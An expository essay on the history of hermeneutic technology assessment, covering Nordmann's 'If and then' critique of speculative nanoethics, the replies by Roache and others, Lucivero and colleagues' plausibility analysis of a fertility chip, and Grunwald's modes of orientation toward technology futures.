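# From Nordmann's "If and then" critique to Grunwald's hermeneutic assessment of technology futures

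## Nanotechnology's promises and the "If and then" critique, 2000 to 2009

Technology futures are statements, stories and images that describe a projected technology together with a projected society. Practitioners of hermeneutic assessment ask what these futures mean and what effects they have in the present, leaving open whether they will come true. The approach owes most to two German philosophers, Alfred Nordmann and Armin Grunwald. In *If and Then* (2007), Nordmann, who was also a historian of science at the Technical University of Darmstadt, argued that ethicists had begun to treat remote technical possibilities as though they were on their way. Grunwald, also a physicist, had headed the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe since 1999. He was already working on methods for examining visions of technology, which he later developed into the hermeneutic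 approach.

The setting for both is technology assessment (TA), research that advises parliaments, publics and developers on the possible consequences of technology. Grunwald (2000), in *Rationality and the use of language*, described TA as moving since the 1960s from studying technologies after the fact towards reflecting on them beforehand, early enough for a society to influence them. TA began with forecasting, impact assessment and policy studies, as van den Ende, Mulder and colleagues (1998) recount in *Traditional and modern Technology Assessment*, and later added "constructive" TA, whose practitioners try to influence a technology while it is still being developed.

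Assessing a technology earlier has a drawback, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and TA researchers call the control dilemma. While a technology is young, developers can change it cheaply, but nobody knows much about its effects. By the time the effects appear, firms, users and laws have adapted to the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

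The dilemma is most severe in new and emerging science and technology (NEST). In *Einleitung*, the introduction to a German volume on vision assessment, Heil, Frey and colleagues explain that these fields stand apart because people expect them to transform a great deal, yet most are very far from application, and for some it is unclear whether the technology could work at all. An assessor who wants to start early therefore has only promises to examine, since there are no products, users or accident records yet.

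### Visions before products

Nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, made speculation about future technology a pressing issue. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined machines that would build things molecule by molecule and make copies of themselves. The corresponding fear was "grey goo", in which such machines escape control and turn the whole world into copies of themselves. TU Delft's lecture slides *Converging Technologies* (2010) still presented this scenario to students. Novelists also took up the subject. Schummer (2004), in *'Societal and Ethical Implications of Nanotechnology'*, cites an online bibliography with 189 English-language titles of nanotechnology fiction from the mid-1980s to November 2003. Official documents were hardly more restrained. The US National Science and Technology Council called its 1999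 brochure on the field "Shaping the World Atom by Atom", and a 2002 report for the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce anticipated that the convergence of nanotechnology with biotechnology, computing and cognitive science would improve human performance.

ITAS runs the office that advises the German Bundestag on technology, and when that office studied nanotechnology, its researchers had to take a position on the visions surrounding it. Lösch, in *Vision Assessment sozio-epistemischer Praktiken*, recalls their irritation around 2000. They could not dismiss the visions as film plots or the fancies of a few eccentrics, because the same visions appeared in research policy and the serious press, especially in the United States. They also feared that exaggerated hopes and exaggerated fears could both lead to a rejection of the technology.

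Part of a method already existed. In 2000 Grunwald and John Grin had edited a book called *Vision Assessment*. Its premise, according to ITAS's 1999 announcement, *Volume 4 of the series "Wissenschaftsethik und Technikfolgenbeurteilung" published*, was that people shape technological systems partly through the visions that guide their development, so anyone who wants to influence events must first discuss those visions critically. In the book's opening plan, *Outline*, Decker (2000) wanted TA to construct visions as well as assess them. The closing chapter, *The Lessons we Learnt*, deals with the visions that guide actors in specific sectors. Nanotechnology was a much harder test because such visions are more like planning goals than like a swarm of self-copying robots.

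In 2004, Grunwald presented vision assessment as a new tool at a joint EU and US seminar on foresight methods in Seville. In a 2007 article on converging technologies, he divided vision assessment into analysis, evaluation and management. As Lösch explains the scheme, analysis means finding out how people in current debates use visions to give meaning to technologies that do not exist. Evaluation means examining the assumptions behind those meanings, both about what is knowable or feasible and about what is good. Management means advising politicians and the public so that they can decide and negotiate without mistaking a vision for a forecast.

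For example, a 2004 brochure from the US National Cancer Institute held out the prospect of curing cancer by 2015. An analyst would trace who repeated the date, to whom, and in support of which budgets. An evaluator would identify the assumption that cancer is fundamentally a problem of molecular engineering, and the preference for cure over prevention that may come with it. The advice to a parliament would then concern how to handle the promise, for instance whether to fund the research for reasons other than the date.

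Grunwald also wanted participants in a debate to state their assumptions about time. Nordmann (2008), in *No Future for Nanotechnology?*, summarises work from 2003 and 2006 in which Grunwald compared three views of the future. On the prognostic view, the future is already given and can be known. On the shaping view, it is open, and human decisions make it. On the evolutionary view, nobody can predict the future, but the past limits what people can do with it. Grunwald did not ask participants to choose between these views, only to say which one they were relying on. He did hold that people who must act have to suppose that they can shape technology, even if this turns out to be an illusion.

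### How the "if" disappears

Nordmann knew this work when he wrote his critique. In his first footnote, he credits Grunwald with attention to the difference between a "constative" nanotechnological future, which speakers state as fact, and a "conditional" one. The paper appeared in April 2007 in the first volume of the journal *NanoEthics* and grew out of a contribution to a 2006 Oxford forum on life extension and enhancement. In it, Nordmann criticizes both enthusiasts for human enhancement and their opponents for lending credibility to a future by arguing over its merits.

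Nordmann accepts that ethicists are right to discuss existing technologies such as glasses, Viagra and cosmetic surgery, which produce what he calls enhancement effects on bodies that remain as limited as before. He objects to the ethics of unlimited lifespans, merged minds and machines, or new senses, all of which presuppose breakthroughs that he judges "theoretically possible at best".

Nordmann objects to the grammar of "if and then" statements. They begin with a possible technical development and continue with a consequence that demands attention now, so that by the end of the sentence the merely possible has become inevitable. He calls this foreshortening the conditional, and his most fully developed example is life extension. He considers the full conditional true and perfectly legitimate: if people were ever able to conquer ageing and become immortal, they would face the question whether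 withholding immortality is tantamount to murder. The foreshortened form is that if you doubt that biomedical research can bring about immortality within some relevant period, you are complicit in murder.

The short version replaces the event in the full version's "if" clause, the conquest of ageing, with an attitude of the listener, and it turns the question in the "then" clause into a verdict. The question about murder would arise only once a treatment existed, while the accusation applies today. The short version also omits the one matter that somebody could investigate, which is how likely the research is to succeed, and when. Without it, support for the research becomes a duty no matter how remote success may be. Speculative ethics, in Nordmann's phrase, serves to "invent a mandate for action".

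Nobody Nordmann quotes makes quite this accusation against the doubters. He cites Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing, who saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. That is a claim about the moral worth of success. It implies that doubters are guilty only if success is also within reach, a premise Nordmann adds himself. He also fails to separate people who object to the research from people who merely doubt that it will work. The accusation has some force against those who object, but none against those who merely doubt.

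Nordmann's other examples are less extreme and more typical. One is that if molecular manufacturing arrives within 20 to 50 years, we must prepare now for global abundance and a new organisation of the economy. Another is that if machines gain ever more agency, we must adjust the criminal code to hold them responsible. Sometimes the only support for a prediction is that somebody has made it. A *Guardian* article of January 2006 said that brain implants and a life expectancy of 110 within 30 years were anything but far-fetched, because this was the most conservative of a range of scenarios. People also use charts of exponential progress to support predictions, and Nordmann shows how one set of workshop minutes interprets brain-computer interfaces in light of such charts.

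A different rhetorical device presents the radical future as more of the same. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan had argued that agriculture, plumbing and clothes are all attempts to transcend our nature, so enhancement is nothing new. Nordmann answers that plumbing made the world more manageable for people who stayed as limited as they were, and that it brought new dependencies along with new powers. Similarly, a railway moves sluggish bodies quickly without making them less sluggish. Nordmann's argument is the stronger one, at least against the remark he quotes. It is less certain that one can separate technology for the body from technology of the body as sharply as he does. He partly admits this in a footnote, where he expects readers to respond with counter-examples.

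Nordmann's treatment of Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord is less convincing. They had proposed a test for bias towards the status quo: someone who objects to both lowering and raising human intelligence should give a reason for thinking the present level is best. Nordmann thinks this reverses the burden of proof, since people who decline to prepare for an unknowable future now have to justify themselves. He finds the same reversal in Bostrom's argument about artificial intelligence. But the test concerns whether a change would be good, which one can consider without believing that the change is coming. Nordmann is really objecting to the use of the test as a reason for urgency. He also concedes that his charge of a false dichotomy does not apply straightforwardly to a second test in Bostrom and Ord's paper.

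### The grounds for refusal

Nordmann thinks this sleight of hand rests on a confusion about what "possible" means. Something is physically possible if it does not contradict the laws of nature, and technically possible if humans can build it. He draws on Alasdair Urquhart, who had complained that philosophers of mind argue from machines that exist only mathematically and forget to ask how much computation a constructible device could perform. In his view, promoters of nanotechnology show that some arrangement of atoms breaks no law of nature and then speak as if engineers could make it. The distinction is sound, but it does not settle particular cases, because what humans can build changes over time and the claim that a device is beyond their reach is also a forecast.

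Nordmann's second reason is that ethical concern is a scarce resource, which ethicists should not waste on incredible futures while actual developments go unexamined. In 2007 he supports this more with examples of such developments than with argument: smart environments full of radio-frequency tags, new materials that might matter as much as plastics did, and electrodes that alter a patient's mood.

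The third ground is the most ambitious, and it does not depend on any forecast. Nordmann holds that radical enhancement cannot be intelligibly imagined. If we think of human beings as more or less integrated wholes of body, mind, history and purpose, a better humanity might mean more people like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, but we have no vantage point from which to tell whether a crowd of Gandhis would be an improvement or would start fighting each other. People may wish they could play the piano like Glenn Gould, but the familiar route to that is education and practice. Anyone who wants a technical route instead has to look at the person as an engineer looks at a product, as a bundle of functions to improve one at a time. Improving strength or intelligence separately in this way loses sight of the human being whom the enhancement was supposed to benefit.

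This argument shows less than Nordmann wants. It counts against grand talk of a better species and explains why enthusiasts' wish lists read like specifications for a consumer product. But many of the disputed proposals concern only a single trait. We can understand what "People live to 150" means and ask who would pay for it. Nordmann also allows that transhumanists, who favour overcoming human limits by technology, need not claim to imagine their future selves. They may welcome the change because it would surprise them, as falling in love does.

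### A question about the present

Nordmann argues that ethicists who ask what the future will bring have no sound basis for judging it. They could appeal to a fixed human nature, but history makes that implausible. They could apply today's values, but the exercise assumes those values will no longer hold. The remaining options are to set rules for future people, which is paternalistic, or not to judge at all.

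He therefore proposes another question: "why should we now accept this or that promise of a technological future?" A promise is made in the present, where it can affect how people spend money and attention and how they see their own bodies. The people who receive it can judge it by the values they already hold. He writes that this kind of ethics "will begin with vision assessment", citing Grunwald's 2004 Seville paper. The critique later set much of the agenda for Grunwald's field, but its positive proposal came from Grunwald.

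Nordmann's proposal is clearest when he returns to life extension. Suppose a biomedical research programme treats human cells as factories whose machinery breaks down and could be repaired. The programme already challenges a certain conception of what a human being is. Citizens and philosophers can debate that challenge today without working out whether repair robots in the bloodstream are more plausible than longer lives through better public health.

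He does not reconcile two positions on how to judge visions. When he introduces vision assessment, he wants its practitioners to judge visions by their likelihood as well as their merit, and to ask how credible the claims are. A few pages later he says that it is not important whether one can tell better scenarios from worse, since one can recognise the reasonable ones by looking at what currently funded research presupposes. The first position calls for better forecasting, which the second treats as unnecessary. Funding is also a doubtful guide to reasonableness, since sponsors can believe in hype too.

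Nordmann exempts two kinds of talk about the future from his critique. The first is the philosophical use of improbable scenarios, such as Descartes's evil demon, which philosophers take seriously enough to learn from without believing them. A debate about immortality can likewise help a society reflect on itself, provided that nobody presents it as foresight. The second is talk about global warming. The claim that the Netherlands will be under water if present trends continue is also conditional, but it led people to examine the "if" by asking whether the trend was real and what could slow it. Nordmann adds that the projection assumes no new capabilities or scientific breakthroughs, only the natural consequences of conditions that humans have created. This criterion is usable, but somebody has to decide, case by case, whether a projected technology needs a breakthrough or only time.

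### Opportunity costs and reality checks

Two years later Nordmann restated the case with Arie Rip, a scholar of science and technology policy at the University of Twente and one of the developers of constructive TA. *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip 2009), a short commentary in *Nature Nanotechnology*, responded to a 2003 warning by three authors in Toronto that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science. By 2009, Nordmann and Rip point out, there was a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. They argue that ethics had now moved ahead of the science, discussing mind-reading devices while neglecting current research. In their explanation, ethical discussion makes a technology look powerful, so its most visionary promoters are the first to ask for it, and a market for nanoethics had formed to meet the demand.

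The editors of a 2007 collection on nanoethics defended early reflection, arguing that remote scenarios merit attention if they are disruptive enough, because considering a few irrelevant worries is better than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip reply that this reasoning omits the opportunity cost, the value of the inquiries that the same people would otherwise have pursued. They are right to include it. A small chance of a vast upheaval can still justify some work, but only if that work is worth more than its best alternative. Nordmann and Rip give examples of neglected topics but do not measure how nanoethicists spent their time, so their view that speculation displaces too much other work rests on judgement.

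Nordmann and Rip's main example of a neglected issue is deep-brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that act directly on the brain. It greatly benefits patients with Parkinson's disease, but it can also alter moods and even personalities. Nordmann had described such patients in 2007, writing that they resume a nearly normal life at the flick of a switch, but that nobody would call remote-controlled humans enhanced, even if they held the remote control themselves. While ethicists were debating machines that read thoughts from the brain, clinicians were using devices that changed how the brain worked. Nordmann and Rip say only that the nanoethics community had mostly overlooked these issues. Medical ethicists had considered them, and Nordmann's 2007 paper cites a chapter by one. The other neglected example is remote monitoring of patients, which was likely to change relations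 between patients, doctors and hospitals without anyone calling it a revolution.

Visions should undergo "reality checks", and Nordmann and Rip carry out two. People who predict brain implants that expose thoughts assume that linguistics, cognitive psychology and neurophysiology will advance as fast as sensors, and they overlook the brain's ability to adapt to an implant and shift functions elsewhere. People who worry that nanomedicine will diagnose far more than doctors can treat assume that more data means more diagnosis. But without a known causal link between a measurement and a disease, the measurement adds no diagnostic power and so creates no new dilemma. The second check is more instructive because it removes an ethical problem that had sounded quite realistic.

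They also want ethicists to stop treating nanotechnology as a single thing. Antibacterial surfaces raise different questions from regenerative medicine or smaller computer chips, and a scientist who works on one of these gets little help from an ethics of the next industrial revolution. Worse, fears about the most futuristic visions can make people wary of all the ordinary work. There is a little evidence that researchers agreed. In *Just a Cog in the Machine?* (2015), two doctoral students in engineering at Berkeley report that the nanoethics texts they read were often too speculative, and one found little on the risks that concerned them in practice.

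Nordmann and Rip call for discussion of the "quality of promises" but offer no procedure for checking them. They admit that there is little incentive, and hardly any institution, to hold people to account for what they claim. According to Heil and colleagues, TA researchers who had tried to test the nanotechnology visions against available knowledge found many of them too futuristic and too vague to test. Failing a test would not have ended a vision's influence. The vision of self-copying nanorobots influenced debates in science, politics and the media, and through them the development of the field, although the people who took it up did not need to believe in it literally.

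## Replies to Nordmann and a toolbox for judging expectations, 2008 to 2011

In 2008 the philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in *NanoEthics*, the journal that had published his critique. She denied that ethicists should avoid speculation. She pointed out that much ordinary moral thinking already consists of imagining possible events and choosing among them, and that many of those events never happen.

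In *Speculative Ethics*, King, Whitaker and Jones, bioethics researchers at the University of Otago, reconstruct Roache's main argument in three steps. Some speculative possibilities would bring great harm or great benefit. We ought to find out which ones, so that we can avoid the harms and pursue the benefits, and this takes ethical analysis. Ethicists should therefore consider future possibilities. If they wait for a technology to arrive, scientists will have developed it without moral guidance. Roache's examples are embryo selection, a response to genetic disease, and carbon capture, a response to global warming. King and colleagues object that both problems already existed, so even an opponent of speculation could approve of working on them. But as they partly concede, somebody still had to evaluate the solutions while they were imaginary.

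### Unlikely outcomes and scarce attention

Roache also opposed restricting ethics to likely scenarios. In a cost-benefit analysis, one multiplies the size of a loss by its probability, so a severe enough outcome can merit preparation even if it is very unlikely. She gave the example of a child trapped in a cave. People send rescuers even when they are unlikely to find the child alive, because so much is at stake.

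When Nordmann and Rip made their opportunity-cost argument in 2009, they cited Roache for the view that ethicists should reflect as early as possible. The argument does little to weaken her position, because she accepted that some projects are too speculative to pursue when the same resources have more worthwhile uses. She and her critics all want ethicists to spend their time where it does the most good, but they disagree about whether a topic's remoteness reliably shows that time on it is badly spent.

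A proper comparison would consider how much ethical work can reduce each harm, as well as the size of the expected loss. Suppose a catastrophe that would kill a million people has one chance in 10,000 of occurring, an expected loss of 100 lives, while an existing medical practice will certainly kill 50. The catastrophe has the larger expected loss, but if a year of ethical work would cut the first toll by 1 per cent and the second by 10 per cent, it would save one expected life in the first case and five in the second. Nordmann's doubts about unimaginable futures carry most weight here, because the comparison depends heavily on how much ethicists can contribute so early in a technology's development. But the control dilemma implies that the same year of work may achieve much less once the technology is established.

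King and colleagues adapt the cave example to make a similar point. If children are lost in several caves and there are too few rescuers, the rescuers should go first where they have the best chance of success. Their other objection is weaker. Roache's argument shows that some remote possibilities deserve attention but not which ones, and King and colleagues think ethicists would have to imagine and evaluate every possible future to find out. A rough first look is enough, just as it is when people choose a present injustice to work on without surveying them all.

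The two sides come closest to agreeing on antibiotics. Roache had used total antibiotic resistance as an example of a future problem that a focus on the present would miss. King and colleagues answer that resistance is already killing people. They cite a meta-analysis of 31 articles in which patients with a methicillin-resistant infection were more likely to die than similar patients whose infection responded to the drug. Yet they concede that it would be right to prepare for total resistance even if the work brought no benefit today. They conclude that current and imminent problems should normally take priority, but that a remote problem can come first if enough is at stake.

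Their evidence that speculation displaces other work is mixed. In 1999 the geneticist Francis Collins described a hypothetical medical appointment in 2010 at which a 23-year-old takes a battery of genetic tests and receives preventive drugs based on the results. Such care did not arrive on schedule. But the Human Genome Project had set aside 5 per cent of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions, and King and colleagues credit this work with producing useful guidelines and legislation despite the mistaken dates. In stem-cell research, they report, debate about the moral status of embryos left informed consent and the exploitation of women largely neglected. This debate did draw attention away from other questions, but it was hardly speculative, because researchers were already destroying embryos.

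Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, offers another defence of speculation, drawing on the development of environmental ethics and looking mainly at information technology. Michelfelder argues that speculative thinking can bring out overlooked values, suggest new ways of framing an issue, and raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask. These benefits do not require the forecast to be likely or correct. Whether they justify speculating depends on whether a present-day case could have prompted the same questions. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, warned that applying the same standards of impact to all bioethics may inappropriately limit its speculative branch.

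### Exploration as a separate activity

Grunwald answered the critics in *NanoEthics* in 2010 and developed his answer in a later book chapter. By then the critics included the research project DEEPEN, whose report urged readers to "Move away from speculative debate!" Grunwald thought the criticism was so serious that either nanoethics had to change direction radically or somebody had to refute the critics with good reasons.

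Grunwald's own solution was to separate applied ethics from what he calls explorative philosophy, two activities that he thought Nordmann and Rip had confused. All ethical judgements about technology depend on knowledge of its consequences, which is always more or less uncertain. Speculation has a place in ethical reflection, provided that somebody examines what kind of knowledge it rests on. But in his view, thinking about speculative developments is explorative philosophy and can never count as applied ethics. Explorative philosophy combines hermeneutics (the interpretation of meaning), philosophical anthropology (which asks what a human being is) and epistemology (here, finding out what anyone really knows about the projected future).

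An applied ethicist might respond to a prediction of brain implants that expose thoughts by drafting privacy rules for them. Whether or not such implants are coming, an explorative philosopher could ask what it would mean to read a thought, what the wish for such a device implies about how we picture the mind, and which parts of the prediction rest on evidence.

King and colleagues also hold that speculative ethics does not fit the model of applied ethics, but they treat this as a reason to do less speculative ethics. Grunwald's conclusion is more reasonable, since philosophers can have purposes other than giving advice. It is also close to Nordmann's exemption for improbable scenarios that nobody mistakes for foresight. But calling the work exploration does not free any time for other topics, so the opportunity-cost argument still applies. Readers outside philosophy may also mistake the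 work for advice, whatever philosophers call it.

Grunwald thought "reality check" was a misleading term for what such work needs, but he acknowledged that the field lacked criteria and procedures for telling mere speculation from more plausible futures. In *Assessing Expectations* (2011), Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink set out to provide some.

### Plausibility in place of truth

Lucivero and Boenink worked at the University of Twente and Swierstra at Maastricht. They agreed with Nordmann and Rip that ethicists should not take promises on trust, but they found the idea of a reality check too simple. It concentrates on whether engineers can build a device, while a typical promise also concerns how people will use the device and why they should want it. And ethicists have to assess statements about the future before anyone can establish whether they are true, if anyone ever can.

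The three philosophers therefore borrow the concept of plausibility from the theory of rhetoric. They call a claim plausible when a particular audience, with its own background knowledge, finds it meaningful and convincing. An ethicist can investigate this in the present by asking how speakers construct a claim and why one audience believes it while another does not.

Their main example is a "fertility chip", a home test for sperm quality that the University of Twente announced in February 2010. According to the announcement, more than 10,000 Dutch couples a year seek help because they cannot have children. Testing the man's sperm requires a specialised laboratory, and often two to five repetitions. The announcement makes three kinds of claim about the chip:

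- **Feasibility:** it can count sperm cells reliably.
- **Usability:** men will carry out the test at home, and a gynaecologist will tell them the result.
- **Desirability:** the test will be less awkward for men, make a reliable diagnosis more likely and perhaps save insurers money.

Lucivero and colleagues find the same structure in an announcement by Philips and bioMérieux of a handheld device for diagnosing heart attacks and similar emergencies. Two press releases are too few to establish a general pattern, and they admit that the claims are not always easy to separate. The division is still useful because the people best able to judge one kind of claim often lack the expertise to judge another.

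### Working through the fertility chip

Ethicists have reason not to simply believe the engineers' claims, because many such claims have failed and researchers make them partly to attract support and money. Lucivero and colleagues therefore begin by asking who is speaking, to whom, and for what strategic purpose. The chip's promoters were addressing lay readers who could not check what they read. They stressed the chip's reliability and mentioned unsolved problems together with plans for solving them. They also described a reassuring experiment in which a researcher added tiny balls to the fluid and the chip distinguished them from the sperm cells.

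The ethicist then visits the laboratory, where researchers discuss with their peers what does not work yet. The chip's principle is simple. Semen flows through a channel beneath a pair of electrodes, and each passing cell briefly changes the electrical resistance. Counting the peaks in the signal gives the number of sperm cells per millilitre. Making a product is harder, because the sensor has to work with tiny quantities of fluid in a device that an untrained person can use. Concentration is also just one indicator of fertility. The researchers still had to find out whether they could measure the cells' movement and shape in a similar way, and specialists disagreed about which reference values to use.

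The laboratory perspective does change the assessment. Few readers of the announcement would have guessed that the researchers did not consider the chip accurate enough to replace the decisive laboratory tests, or to give a usable result from one measurement. The authors describe the laboratory as "less tainted by strategic considerations", which is suitably modest, since researchers may also want to impress a visiting ethicist. Access could be a greater difficulty. Two of the authors worked at the university that had announced the chip, and a company with a secret product might be less willing to let an ethicist in.

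Even a device that works may depend on social arrangements that do not exist. Developers imagine who will use their product, where and how, and the authors call this imagined use the "fictive script". In the chip's script, a man performs the test in private, sees only that he has completed it successfully, and hears the result from the gynaecologist. To bring out the script's assumptions, the ethicist describes the procedure in detail, asking where the man gets the chip, how many times he must repeat the test, what the gynaecologist does when the man brings in the analyser, and when the result is reliable.

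Gynaecologists, nurses, general practitioners, laboratory chemists and patients then discuss the description in interviews or in workshops like those used in constructive TA. They know the existing practice better than the engineers do, so they can reject some of the assumptions and identify what would have to change in clinics, in law or in how laboratories organise testing. They may also think of uses that the developers did not intend. Lucivero and colleagues suggest, for example, that bull traders might use the chip to document an animal's fertility. They report no such interviews or workshops, so they illustrate the procedure but do not test it.

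The announcement promises privacy, better care and lower costs, which hardly anyone objects to. Following vision assessment, the authors look for the values behind these promises and ask whether everyone shares them. Engineers may like the chip because it is accurate, doctors because they control the result, and patients because it is portable. They can all welcome the chip and still disagree about how it should be used. For example, a patient may claim the freedom to skip further tests at the clinic, while the doctor claims a responsibility to check the quality of the first test.

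Swierstra and Rip had identified recurring patterns of moral argument in past debates about new technology. Applied to the chip, these patterns suggest further disputes, over equal opportunities for men and women, the medicalisation of everyday life and a decline in the quality of care.

The authors also look for what they call soft impacts, changes in daily routines, how people experience their bodies, power relations and who is responsible for what. A man who has to test himself constantly for a month and then wait for the gynaecologist's verdict may not find the device user-friendly. Testing at home gives him more autonomy, but also new obligations. It may also affect his partner's feelings and behaviour, and through them how he uses the device.

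### Techno-moral change

The analysis so far takes people's moral standards as given, but new technologies can change those standards, a process the authors call techno-moral change. Their best example is the contraceptive pill. By separating sex from procreation, it contributed to the emancipation of women and undermined one of the main grounds on which people had condemned homosexuality. An ethicist who had assessed the pill only by the morality of its day would have missed some of its most important effects. The authors conclude that judging visions of the future by present-day morality is "unduly conservative".

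Their main finding is that claims about feasibility, and to a lesser extent usability, are usually too speculative, while claims about desirability are not speculative enough. Promoters imagine remarkable devices but assume that society will still want health, safety and a clean environment, and will understand these as it does today. A plea for less speculation, such as Nordmann and Rip's, is therefore good advice about engineering but bad advice about moral questions.

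The evidence for this is a handful of promises and some well-known historical cases, all chosen because morality did change. It includes no technologies that spread widely and left moral norms much as they were. Even so, the asymmetry is to be expected, because people who need funding have an incentive to exaggerate what a device will do and no incentive to suggest that it may unsettle their sponsors' values.

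The finding also conflicts more fundamentally with Nordmann, who wanted people to judge technological promises by the values they already hold. Lucivero and colleagues are right that these values may change, but predicting what people will accept does not show that they will be right to accept it. One can combine the two positions by treating moral change as another possible consequence of a technology. People can then use their present values to decide whether they would welcome a society in which nobody expects much privacy.

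### Whose plausibility?

The authors themselves raise an objection to the definition of plausibility. If a claim is plausible whenever its audience finds it so, an ethicist seems to have no grounds for calling a widely believed promise too futuristic. Lay people may also accept what experts reject, and groups of experts may disagree with one another.

The authors reply that all such judgements depend on background knowledge, which is itself open to criticism. Lay people may be unable to assess the engineering, while an engineer may know little about how clinics work. Both may have given no thought to how technology and morality affect each other. An ethicist can compare their judgements to find the gaps, then broaden the discussion in two directions. Horizontal broadening means consulting more kinds of people and sources of information. Vertical broadening means adding historical knowledge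 about promises that failed, users who surprised designers, and norms that changed. The authors do not think history can prove a claim plausible or implausible, but they expect it to correct one-sided views.

This answers the charge of relativism well, but it brings back some of what the authors had set aside. A judgement that has survived more perspectives and more history is better only if it is less likely to be wrong, which for a claim about the future means less likely to be false. Plausibility can therefore substitute for truth only while the truth is unavailable.

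The same promise can also look doubtful or reasonable depending on whether it is compared with past promises that failed or with inventions that experts had dismissed. The authors give no rule for choosing between such historical cases, or for resolving disagreements that remain after the broadening. They leave the decision to democratic deliberation, which the ethicist is supposed to inform. The method also does not produce probabilities, so it cannot determine which remote possibilities are worth an ethicist's time, the question on which Roache and her critics disagreed.

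While Grunwald was moving away from plausibility as a test, Lucivero continued to develop it. *Ethical Assessments of Emerging Technologies* (2016) combines methods from several disciplines and applies them to two emerging biomedical technologies. Lucivero finds that TA pays too little attention to moral questions, while the ethics bodies that advise governments and regulate biomedical research pay too little attention to the technologies and to the societies that will use them. Lucivero therefore proposes to make ethical inquiry part of TA. To explain how an analysis of plausibility can help citizens deliberate about whether a technology is acceptable, the book draws on pragmatist ethics, which treats moral rules as tools that people revise when circumstances change.

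## Grunwald's turn to reading futures as statements about the present, 2012 to 2017

Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink wanted to help people judge which promises deserve belief, whereas Grunwald wanted advice that an assessor could give without settling that question. In a 2012 article on synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms), he called for a "hermeneutic" technology assessment. He had a practical need for this because he directed not only ITAS but also the Bundestag's technology assessment office, which had to advise members of parliament on nanotechnology, human enhancement and synthetic biology while others predicted anything from paradise to apocalypse.

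### Three modes of orientation

In 2013 Grunwald distinguished three ways in which statements about the future can guide a decision, depending on how far the statements agree. Grunwald (2015), in *Die hermeneutische Erweiterung der Technikfolgenabschätzung*, a short article on the "hermeneutic extension" of TA, compares them roughly as follows:

| | Mode 1: prognostic | Mode 2: scenario-based | Mode 3: hermeneutic |
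|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among futures | They converge on one | They differ within limits | They diverge without limits |
| Knowledge behind them | Causal and statistical | Models, stakeholders' knowledge | Associations, qualitative arguments |
| Role of value judgements | Small | Depends on the case | Large |
| What an adviser can offer | The best decision | Strategies that work in several futures | A clearer view of the present debate |

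In the first mode, an adviser makes a forecast from present knowledge and uses it to derive the best decision, as when a council uses birth figures to plan its schools. Grunwald thinks this seldom works for contested social questions. Forecasters have to add assumptions about values and politics that no causal law supports, and people may change their behaviour when they hear the forecast. He compares this to weather forecasting, which is most reliable in settled weather, when people need it least.

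His example of the second mode is energy. Published scenarios of world demand in 2050 differed by a factor of two to four, so no single plan could be the best. Analysts could still exclude the extremes and look for measures that would be useful across the remaining range. This approach has limits, because for any measure somebody can invent a future in which it does harm.

The third mode is for fields where nobody has valid arguments for ruling out any of the futures. There, Grunwald asks what the futures show about the present. People compose a future out of what they know, value, hope and fear, so the differences between futures reflect disagreements that exist today. An assessor can tell a parliament what those disagreements are and which assumptions the participants have left unstated. Grunwald admits that this is far more modest than telling parliament what to do. At best, it makes the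 debate better informed and more open.

Only the third mode is hermeneutic in this sense, because in the other two the adviser treats a future as information about what may happen. But one can read any future, even a sober one, as evidence about its authors. Grunwald asks whether forecasts and scenarios also have a hermeneutic side, hidden behind seemingly objective columns of figures.

Grunwald pictures the modes as a cone that opens from the present. A forecast has an angle of zero degrees, the hermeneutic mode has an angle of 180, and scenarios cover everything between, which he expects to be most of TA's work. He warns that the cone wrongly suggests a firm edge, but the lack of one is a bigger problem than he allows. Anyone who declares a field open at 180 degrees has to conclude that no argument excludes even its strangest futures, which is itself a judgement about plausibility. Nordmann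 and Rip's check on nanomedicine suggests that one can sometimes rule out a particular future even in a highly speculative field.

### Responsibility for a story

Grunwald developed the idea in a 2014 article and a 2016 book, both on responsible research and innovation (RRI), a policy and research programme whose supporters want to build responsibility into innovation from the start. He gives the argument most compactly in *Assigning meaning to NEST by technology futures* (Grunwald, 2017).

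Grunwald holds that a successful experiment may fascinate specialists but starts no public or ethical debate until somebody connects it with possible consequences for society. People usually do this by telling a story about the future, which gives the research a social meaning and affects what people then see as an opportunity or a risk. Enhancement technology, for example, can appear as a way to offset natural inequalities or to win the competition for influential positions. The geneticist Craig Venter presented synthetic biology as a solution to the world's energy problem, while others spoke of "playing God". People who accept Venter's story will ask about yields and costs, while those who accept the other will ask whether humans should create life at all.

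Supporters of RRI usually discuss responsibility for what a technology may do later. Grunwald points out that telling a story about a technology's future is already an action. Its author has a purpose, chooses a means such as a text, diagram or film, and intervenes in a debate, with effects that may or may not be intended. Suppose a company announces that its brain implant will cure depression within ten years, and a health ministry responds by training fewer therapists. Patients may go without treatment long before anyone knows whether the implant works. People can hold the company responsible for its announcement now, whatever happens to the implant.

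The first step of the argument is too strong. Opponents of stem-cell research, for example, didn't need a story about the future to object to the destruction of embryos. Grunwald's claim fits early nanotechnology much better, since almost everything people found exciting or alarming about it lay in the future.

Grunwald describes his hermeneutic approach in two ways that do not quite agree. In 2015 he presented hermeneutic advice as an alternative to reasoning from consequences. In 2017 he wrote that responsibility for meaning still involves reasoning from consequences, but from those of the story told about a technology instead of those of the technology itself. The later description is more accurate, and it means that anyone who blames an author for a story's effects has to show that the story had them.

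### Nanotechnology in the hermeneutic circle

Grunwald borrows the hermeneutic circle from the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer to describe what happens to a story once it is in circulation. In Gadamer's account, people reach a new understanding by going over a subject repeatedly in conversation with others. In Grunwald's version, an initial stimulus links a line of research to a story about the future. Other people pass the story on, dispute it, add to it or propose a rival. A group may then agree on a revised meaning, which others challenge in the next round. Grunwald also calls the process a spiral, because the participants never return to exactly the same point.

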